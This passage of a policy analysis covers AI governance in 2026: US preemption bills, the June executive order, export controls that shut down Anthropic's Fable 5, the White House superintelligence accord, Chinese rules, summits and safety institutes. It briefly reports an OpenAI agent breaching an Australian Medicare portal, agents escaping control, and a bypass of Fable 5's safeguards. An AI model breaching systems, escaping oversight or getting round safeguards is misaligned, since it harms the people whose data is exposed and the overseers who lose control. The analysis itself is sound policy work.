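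The leading bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft of June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, large developers would have had to hire independent auditors every six months and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). These requirements would be far stricter than SB 53's, so a federal override would not necessarily weaken the rules.

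The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mainly with risk transparency and incident reporting, and they don't apply to ordinary startups. The FRONTIER Act would still let states regulate companies that deploy or use AI, and a startup with 30 staff is most likely to face rules of that kind. The bill would therefore mostly relieve large companies, though its supporters can defend it as a help to small ones.

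The midterms have made a broad override less likely. Democrats won both houses, with 56 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They are still four short of the 60 votes most bills need. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the override into a minimum standard, which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. New York could then probably keep its 72-hour reporting deadline, and large developers would still have to follow different rules in different states. A minimum wouldn't give Schruers the single national standard he wants, and it would change almost nothing for the startup that fine-tunes someone else's model.

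## When national governments act on catastrophic risk

A US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer in the world. No summit or UN body has come close to doing that. The president whose administration issued the order calls warnings about AI a hoax. The case is evidence against the claim that national governments neglect catastrophic risk because they care more about growth, though how strong it is depends on what the officials were worried about.

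Officials who see AI as a security problem worry about who might use a model, such as a foreign spy or a criminal, while people concerned about existential risk worry about the system itself, whoever owns it. Both may want to test a powerful model before its release, but they will often disagree about what to do next. A government can reduce the danger from spies by limiting access to trusted users and letting its own defenders use the model first, but neither step reduces the danger from a model that nobody can control.

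### The June order

Worries about competitiveness weakened a 2026 US executive order on AI but did not stop it. Anthropic prompted the order in April by warning that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, as Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts. Officials drafted the order, but Trump postponed the signing because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Fortune (2026). He signed a version less than two weeks later, on 2 June. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to outside partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30 (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)).

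The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with three parts:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
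3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) nevertheless calls the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI.

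The order is about cyberattacks. It doesn't mention biological weapons, loss of control or extinction, and it promises not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people who attended briefings, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which is hard to justify on security grounds because nobody can recall them after their release. The administration may want American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

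Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, so a company could lose control of a model long before the government sees it. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, uses it for its own research all summer and releases it in October. The government would first see it in September, after six months in which the model could have escaped from the company's computers.

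### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory restrictions on Anthropic. The company had just launched Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

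A report from another company, Amazon, seems to have prompted the letter. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks (Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control agency, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

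In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. If they are right, the shutdown did little to improve safety, but outsiders can't check because the government has not published its evidence.

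The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the agency had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to let the agency regulate such access. An Anthropic customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

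The letter's terms suggest that officials were worried about foreign intelligence rather than a model escaping human control. As written, it left Americans free to use both models, though a user's nationality has no bearing on whether a model might escape control. It also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models, quite possibly including people who had worked on making them safe.

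Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The company had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls (DW). The episode reached the last of the six steps of traction, changed conduct. But it is hardly evidence of concern about extinction, since officials acted because of hacking and foreign access.

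### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the administration now runs a licensing system in practice. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It was preparing a broad launch in July once the administration had approved it. Kessler later told Congress that companies know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order.

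The centre is close to the Democratic Party, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, but a company that has just seen the government shut down a rival's product is under more pressure to agree to a request.

The word "licensing" makes the system sound too orderly. A company applying for a licence can normally find out what standard it has to meet and appeal a refusal. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, notes that in October outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. It was also unclear whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. That matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

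### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of oversight: technical controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

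Trump also ordered officials that day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The phrase has lost most of its value as a sign of concern, because a search of American documents for it will now turn up routine memos about chatbots.

The summer's incidents and the call for a slowdown from Amodei, Altman and Musk probably did the most to bring about the accord. The midterm elections were also five weeks away.

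The accord comes closer to addressing loss of control than the June order does. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during both training and deployment. They also promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second promise concerns what a model might do without being told to, whatever its user's nationality.

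Trump had not been persuaded by the warnings, and had mocked them at the UN about a week earlier. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that he repeatedly called them a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for concerns like Amodei's. He could believe without contradiction that AI agents shouldn't break into hospitals and that talk of extinction is nonsense. The first belief led to commitments, but it would not show up in a count of his speeches.

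A less flattering explanation is that the accord was a way to avoid legislation. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and called the standards "morally binding" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The accord's text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. Officials may well have wanted to reduce the number of rogue agents and also to avoid passing a new law.

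The task force that Trump created in October should provide some evidence about which mattered more. Its findings are due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Under its charter, the group will consider whether companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It will also consider the consequences of excessive regulation. At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers to study "model control and accountability", alongside cyber and biological risks (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). A recommendation to make reporting compulsory would suggest that the accord was a first step towards law.

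#### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials met the six companies and set some. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it plans to monitor the alignment of its models and stop them from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. Kratsios, who had complained in New Delhi about a focus on speculative risks, attended the meeting.

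The commitment to hire an auditor is specific, because outsiders can check whether a company has done so, but it is weak. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on December 31, receive the report in 2028 and still meet the commitment. The accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes, so two companies could pass very different audits.

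### China's warnings and China's law

Chinese official publications contain stronger warnings than the American orders. In November 2026, an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

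The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* was partly about international politics, so it isn't a pure example of domestic concern. It does suggest that party officials can now discuss human extinction without embarrassment, though companies don't have to follow what a journal publishes.

China's binding rules for AI companies mostly concern issues other than catastrophic risk. Under rules from August 2023, a provider of generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment before release. According to Zhang and colleagues, the provider must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and is reasonably reliable. A model that could copy itself onto other computers might pass this assessment if its answers were politically acceptable.

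China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework does mention loss of control, and its 2025 update made preventing it a principle. In February 2025 the government also listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its national emergency plan. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the authorities take catastrophe seriously. They may be right, but the list also includes data security, so being listed doesn't show that officials expect mass deaths.

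On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could cover training and internal use, which the American framework mostly misses. But they may have little to do with catastrophic risk. China already has a recommended standard that covers everything from collecting training data to monitoring after release, and its 31 risk categories concern matters such as content, discrimination and commercial fairness.

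China's motives are hard to tell. Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI in April 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents escaped, so the incidents can't explain how the concern began. China already had an emergency system for epidemics and natural disasters, and adding AI to it was a modest step. The incidents may help explain why China's language became so much stronger in November. Rivalry with the United States may also help explain it, since a warning about runaway AI is also a criticism of the companies that were running the agents.

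### An Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

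This was purely an incident, with no foreign rival or classified test involved. The intruder was an AI agent, so the case was closer to loss of control than a spy's misuse of Fable 5 would have been. Yet a politician could condemn it without having any opinion about extinction. Voters understand that a company's software got into a health system and that nobody told their government for about three months.

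Australia can require companies that operate there to report such breaches promptly but, like Barbados, it has little power over the laboratory that trains the next agent. The US government had much more power over Anthropic in June, although the public knew of no serious harm from Fable 5. The contrast suggests that a government's jurisdiction affects what it can do at least as much as its level of concern does.

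### How far the measures went

The table gives the furthest step that each measure reached, whatever the concern behind it.

| Measure | What seems to have moved the government | Furthest step | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | A company's warning about hacking ability | Institution that tests models | Cyberattacks |
| US export controls on Anthropic | A report of bypassed safeguards | Changed conduct, for 19 days | Foreign access to hacking ability |
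| White House accord | Rogue agents and warnings from company heads | Specific commitment | Misuse, and hacking by models themselves |
| China's 2023 rules | Worries about public opinion and security | Binding rule | Mostly content |
| China's governance framework | Emergency planning | Wording in an official text | Many risks, including loss of control |
| Australia's response | An incident | Mention, with rules under discussion | Health data and late notification |

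The strongest measures in the table have the least to do with loss of control. National governments have addressed loss of control directly only through voluntary commitments and non-binding guidance. California's law on catastrophic risk goes further than any of these national measures.

The accord compares well with the international texts in some ways. The Call for Control asked companies for independent evaluation, and eight days later six of them promised it to the White House. The accord also has no qualifier like the Paris Call's "where appropriate", and it now has a date for hiring auditors.

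More importantly, the accord requires companies to fix any problems they find, but not to hold a model back if they can't. At least five of the six companies had promised in Seoul to stop in that case. The American government asked less of these companies than the summit did, even though it has much more power over them.

### What the security route costs

Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the government published its hacking test, developers could train models to pass it and criminals could learn from the questions. But De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Officials could likewise publish which abilities trigger a review. Otherwise, developers can't prepare for the review, and nobody outside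 government can tell whether officials consider loss of control.

Discretion makes the decisions harder to trust. Conner imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a new model before an election, or blocks a company whose competitor he has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when Lutnick sent his letter, so people could reasonably wonder whether the dispute had influenced him. Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same for good reasons.

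Private warnings can also distort incentives. If warning the White House can take a competitor's product off the market, companies have reason to look for dangerous flaws in each other's models, but also to exaggerate them. A developer that finds a flaw in its own model may hesitate to report it. An independent assessment that others could read would reduce both problems.

The decisions also largely escape public debate. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how decisions about who may use frontier models are quietly moving out of open politics. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed Lutnick's letter and hadn't needed to. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

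The main counterargument is speed. Lutnick acted within days of Fable 5's launch, whereas Congress had not passed a frontier-safety law by December. If a model were about to help someone shut down a power grid, delay would matter far more than the lack of a hearing. A statute could allow a fast temporary order and then require the government to give reasons and defend the order in court. Anthropic supports a legal power of roughly this kind, and said so on the day it lost its models.

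### Misuse, rivalry and loss of control

The June order addresses only one of the UN panel's three conditions for loss of control, the ability to pursue a misaligned goal. An agent would have to be good at hacking to escape, so the classified test may provide some evidence about loss of control, even though its designers had criminals and spies in mind. It provides little evidence about whether the model would try to escape.

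In principle, the September accord covers both an AI agent's goal and its environment. Monitoring alignment could reveal a misaligned goal, and better controls on access could keep the agent from acting on it. But companies will design the controls and choose the auditors, and they face no penalty for doing either badly. Mackenzie Arnold of the research institute LawAI calls the companies' voluntary reports insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious incidents and more information about how companies use models internally.

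A government that treats AI as a security matter may also make loss of control more likely. In the June order, Trump called for "the best and most secure technology" to reach users rapidly and promised to strengthen America's global dominance in AI. He later asked American companies not to slow down, to stay ahead of China, according to Mint. An official who fears a Chinese lead has good reason to test a model for hacking and keep it from foreigners, but also to want the next model sooner. If tests showed that the next model couldn't be controlled, the official would have to choose between risking a Chinese lead and risking loss of control. Neither the order nor the accord requires the company to stop in that case.

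## How international talks and national laws affect each other

An agreement to hold back uncontrollable models would need support from more people than the diplomats who negotiated it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game. A leader negotiates with foreign governments and also with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home, and people at either level can block the deal. Putnam calls the set of deals that would win approval at home a country's win-set. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

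Domestic approval of an international agreement can take forms other than a vote. If a government relies on AI companies to volunteer their models for testing and the companies refuse, the agreement has failed at home even if parliament supports it.

### A startup lobby at the negotiating table

Suppose two countries are negotiating how many days before release a developer must give outside testers access to a frontier model. Country A has a frontier developer, and its legislature would accept up to 60 days. Country B's legislature would reject anything under 20 days. The governments could agree on any number from 20 to 60, and would settle on 40 if they split the difference. A startup lobby then persuades legislators in Country A to lower their limit.

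| Country A's limit | Terms both legislatures would accept | Result if they split the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 20 to 60 days | 40 days |
| 30 days | 20 to 30 days | 25 days |
| 15 days | None | No deal |

If the legislature will accept at most 30 days, the lobby has helped Country A's negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject 40. Country B then has to accept a weaker rule or go without one. If the legislature will accept at most 15 days, the two countries can't agree on any rule. Country A's government may then regret the lobby's success, because if the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, even a 20-day rule could have left both better off.

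Country B also has to work out whether the limit is real, since negotiators have a reason to exaggerate the opposition they face at home. Even an honest negotiator can be wrong about the limit. If the governments signed at 40 days and the lobby then won over the legislature, Country A would break its promise without meaning to. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. Foreign governments have good reason to worry about it when dealing with the United States, where 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. The same obstacle gives American negotiators some leverage that Chinese negotiators lack, because few people would believe a Chinese diplomat who said that parliament might reject a deal.

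Negotiators can sometimes reverse this loss with a small concession. Putnam points out that a concession helps most when it changes the minds of people who could tip the decision, even if it is worth little to the country as a whole. Exempting small developers that don't train frontier models would barely reduce safety, and it might return Country A's limit to 60 days. The exemption wouldn't work if large developers were funding the campaign and only claiming to speak for startups. A frightening incident could also raise the limit by making the lack of an agreement look more dangerous.

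### What a summit changed in 1978

Summits and national measures often come close together, but timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. Putnam's account of the 1978 economic summit in Bonn shows how much evidence such a claim needs. West Germany promised extra stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to try for 7% growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to end price controls on American oil. The three governments carried out nearly all of these commitments.

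Putnam argues that foreign pressure was necessary but could not have worked alone. Each government had a faction that already wanted the policy but was losing the argument. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. American negotiators occasionally invited other governments to press Washington harder about its oil imports. People on both sides of the American dispute agreed that the Bonn pledge was instrumental in Carter's final decision. Putnam could draw on such insiders' accounts, but the evidence about AI is mostly thinner.

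### The American order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order required AI developers to share safety results with the US government, according to the BBC's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety*.

A summit can act as a deadline, because governments don't like to arrive with nothing to announce. Shortly before leaving for Bletchley, Vice President Kamala Harris said at the White House that American measures would "serve as a model for international action" (DailyAI, *Dissecting the landmark White House executive order on AI*). If Biden wanted the United States to look like the leader, the timing of his executive order worked. GZERO Media (2023) wrote that he drew some attention away from the British host, Rishi Sunak.

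But the order also had domestic origins. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* describes how Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of Biden's AI strategy, came to think that people weren't worried enough. Experts had told him that tools like ChatGPT would soon exploit holes in computer code and imitate voices. Miller (2023) notes in *AI Orders and Summits and Forums, Oh My!* that the Senate also held one of its AI forums in the week of the summit. Timing alone is therefore almost as good a reason to link the order to the Senate as to the Bletchley summit.

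Dated drafts of Biden's order would help to settle whether the Bletchley summit influenced it. If officials had already drafted the duty to share safety results before Britain announced the summit in June 2023, the summit can at most have affected when Biden signed. Messages in which officials moved the signing forward because of the summit would show that it affected the timing. Any earlier signing would have mattered little in the end, since Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later.

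The Seoul deadline for companies' safety frameworks is a better example, since it probably prompted some of those frameworks. But governments can also act without an upcoming AI summit, as Trump did when he signed the June 2026 order.

### Safety institutes and their names

Britain set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own institute that month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) finds that the British process leading up to the summit heavily influenced all three. The institutes do research, help develop standards and work with foreign counterparts, all centred on testing advanced models. They cannot regulate companies,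 unlike the EU's AI Office, which does similar testing.

The summits' influence probably varied by country. Britain already had its taskforce, so the Bletchley summit may have done little more than give it a new name and a larger audience. Singapore designated an existing research centre as its safety institute in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, and Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre's work had really changed. A better test would compare budgets and staff before and after the summits, in countries that attended and in similar countries that didn't.

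In San Francisco in November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of their AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said in its mission statement that it was building on a text from the Seoul summit six months earlier. The members planned to study the risks of advanced AI, develop common ways of testing it, agree on how to interpret the results and share their tools with countries at every level of development.

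Since then the word "safety" has disappeared from three of the most important names.

| Body | First name | Name in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (AISI) |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |

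The network changed its name in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It used "safety" only in the network's old name and never used "risk". It discussed public trust, which officials hoped would encourage people to adopt AI and so create jobs. Two months later, governments left "safety" and "risk" out of the New Delhi declaration.

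The network's work has changed less than the names used for it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first joint guidance, which members completed in July for outside evaluators. The guidance covers capability elicitation, which means trying hard to get a model to show what it can do before concluding that it can't do something. Evaluators still need to do this to find dangerous abilities.

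The British institute has also influenced its own government. On 29 November 2026 its officials wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs and warned of a tipping point. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

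A cyberattack had also hit the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites a commentator who thinks it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham's attention. But the government could not have received such a letter without having its own testers to write it. If Bletchley helped the institute grow, this is probably the summit's most important effect on British policy, though it took three years to appear.

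Other governments have invested less. The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British one gets, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### From a company's promise to a legal duty

Anthropic began publishing a safety framework voluntarily in 2023. Companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish their own, and California made it a legal duty with SB 53 in 2025. The main advance is that a developer in California breaks the law if it ignores its published framework, though it can still rewrite it. SB 53 leaves out the most demanding promise the companies made in Seoul, which was to stop if a model was too dangerous.

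It is less clear that the Seoul promise caused the California duty. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which already called for a written safety protocol, in February 2024, three months before the summit. In SB 53, legislators noted that major developers had made publishing such frameworks an industry practice, which suggests that the companies influenced the law more directly than the summit did. Seoul may still have helped indirectly, since some companies published their frameworks only as the Seoul deadline approached, and a common practice is easier to turn into law.

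Drafting records would be better evidence than the order of events. They might show that legislators took wording from the Seoul text, or that a company dropped its opposition to a law because it had already promised to do what the law would require.

### Britain's missing AI bill

Talks can also substitute for law. A leader who hosts a summit gets publicity and stature without having to pass a law, and Putnam suspected in 1988 that Western governments were already designing summits for this purpose.

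Sunak's government hosted the international AI summit at Bletchley but left the development of frontier models unregulated in Britain. Labour won the 2024 election promising to regulate it, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman 2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that it had not yet done so. The promised bill had still not appeared in September 2026, two months after Burnham became prime minister, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

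However, British politicians were reluctant to pass AI laws long before the Bletchley summit gave them an alternative. In 2016 a Commons committee wanted more study before any regulation, and in 2022 the government told regulators to avoid "hypothetical or low risks". Ritchie and colleagues also recall that Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", and that policy did not immediately follow. The summit therefore can't be why Britain began to avoid regulation, though it might be part of why Britain continued.

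The other hosts don't show a clear pattern either. South Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its parliament passed a general AI law that December. France hosted the Paris summit after the EU's AI Act had come into force. India has no frontier-safety law, but neither do most countries that have never hosted a summit.

The British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which he defined as AI capable of seriously damaging the country's security. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict precursors of such systems, and it calls on Britain to lead an international coalition for a global ban. Bills like this rarely pass without the government's support.

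In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (both quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

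Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that a less publicised proposal went further. It would add a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. The government would have no reason to ask for this power if it had settled for summits instead of laws, though a company in California might still refuse to let British inspectors in. The problem is more likely to be indecision, since Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes ministers struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

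The case that Britain's summit took the place of an AI law is weak without cabinet papers showing why ministers delayed the AI bill. They may have delayed it because international talks had relieved the pressure to pass it, because they feared driving away American investment, or because they gave other bills priority.

### Burnham's choice of the G20

Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27–28 November. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four aims: people should be able to notice problems with AI systems and intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit.

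It seems unlikely that Burnham chose the G20 because he expected easy agreement there. The United States is a member, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Burnham could get agreement more easily from the governments behind the Call for Control, or from the House of Commons, where his party has a majority.

A G20 compact would be hard to obtain but easy for Britain to accept. Because the group's statements aren't binding, Britain would probably take on fewer duties than under even a short statute. Burnham would also have a year before anyone could say he had failed. However, Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports that he acknowledged the world can't wait until the 2027 summit to act. That acknowledgement makes the lack of a domestic bill harder to defend.

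Leaders can also use international talks to get policies adopted at home, as Schmidt did. The G20 talks will strengthen British law if Burnham's ministers use them to push a bill past reluctant colleagues, but weaken it if ministers tell MPs to wait for Manchester. The first sign will be whether the government's plans for the next session of Parliament include a frontier AI bill.

A researcher would need to find people asking for different things in different forums, or switching forums soon after a defeat, to show that they chose a forum for its leniency. American companies that lose in state legislatures and then ask the federal government to override state laws fit this pattern better than anyone at the UN does.

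### When national rules come first

National rules can also influence international ones. The network's July 2026 guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a publication of the American standards agency. The evidence of influence is unusually good here because the network's members acknowledge the source. The US government, which totally rejects global governance of AI, has therefore supplied a starting point for international testing practice. It can accept this because no country has to follow the guidance.

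Thresholds spread in a similar way. In 2024 Belfield described the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in Biden's order as an emerging standard, and California and New York use it in their laws even though the order is no longer in force. Legislators may copy a number mainly because it is available, so its adoption is weak evidence that it separates dangerous models from safe ones.

Burnham's four aims may also have domestic origins. The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who questioned him on 30 November, writes in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that many of the principles were in a report he and fellow MPs had published two weeks earlier. Byrne has an interest in taking credit, but comparing the two texts would test his claim. AISI plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so British officials might supply other countries with a standard before Britain has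 its own frontier-safety law.

### Sharing research without sharing rules

Governments can agree on what scientists should study even when they can't agree on regulation. In May 2026, Singapore gathered more than 100 people from 13 countries to set priorities for AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the result. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and Shanghai AI Lab, though all took part as individuals.

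The research priorities exclude policy by design and focus on "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that protects everyone and gives rivals little advantage. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety standards. The priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and clear red lines for abilities that could undermine human control.

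A startup lobby can't block a research agenda, because no legislature has to approve it. But developers don't have to use what the researchers find. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

Some of the research could still make a later agreement easier. One proposal is to build hardware that would let a company, or even a state, prove that it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. China objects to inspections that would expose its models, and American legislators are unlikely to trust Chinese promises that nobody can check. If the hardware worked, the Chinese government and the U.S. Senate might accept terms that they would reject today.
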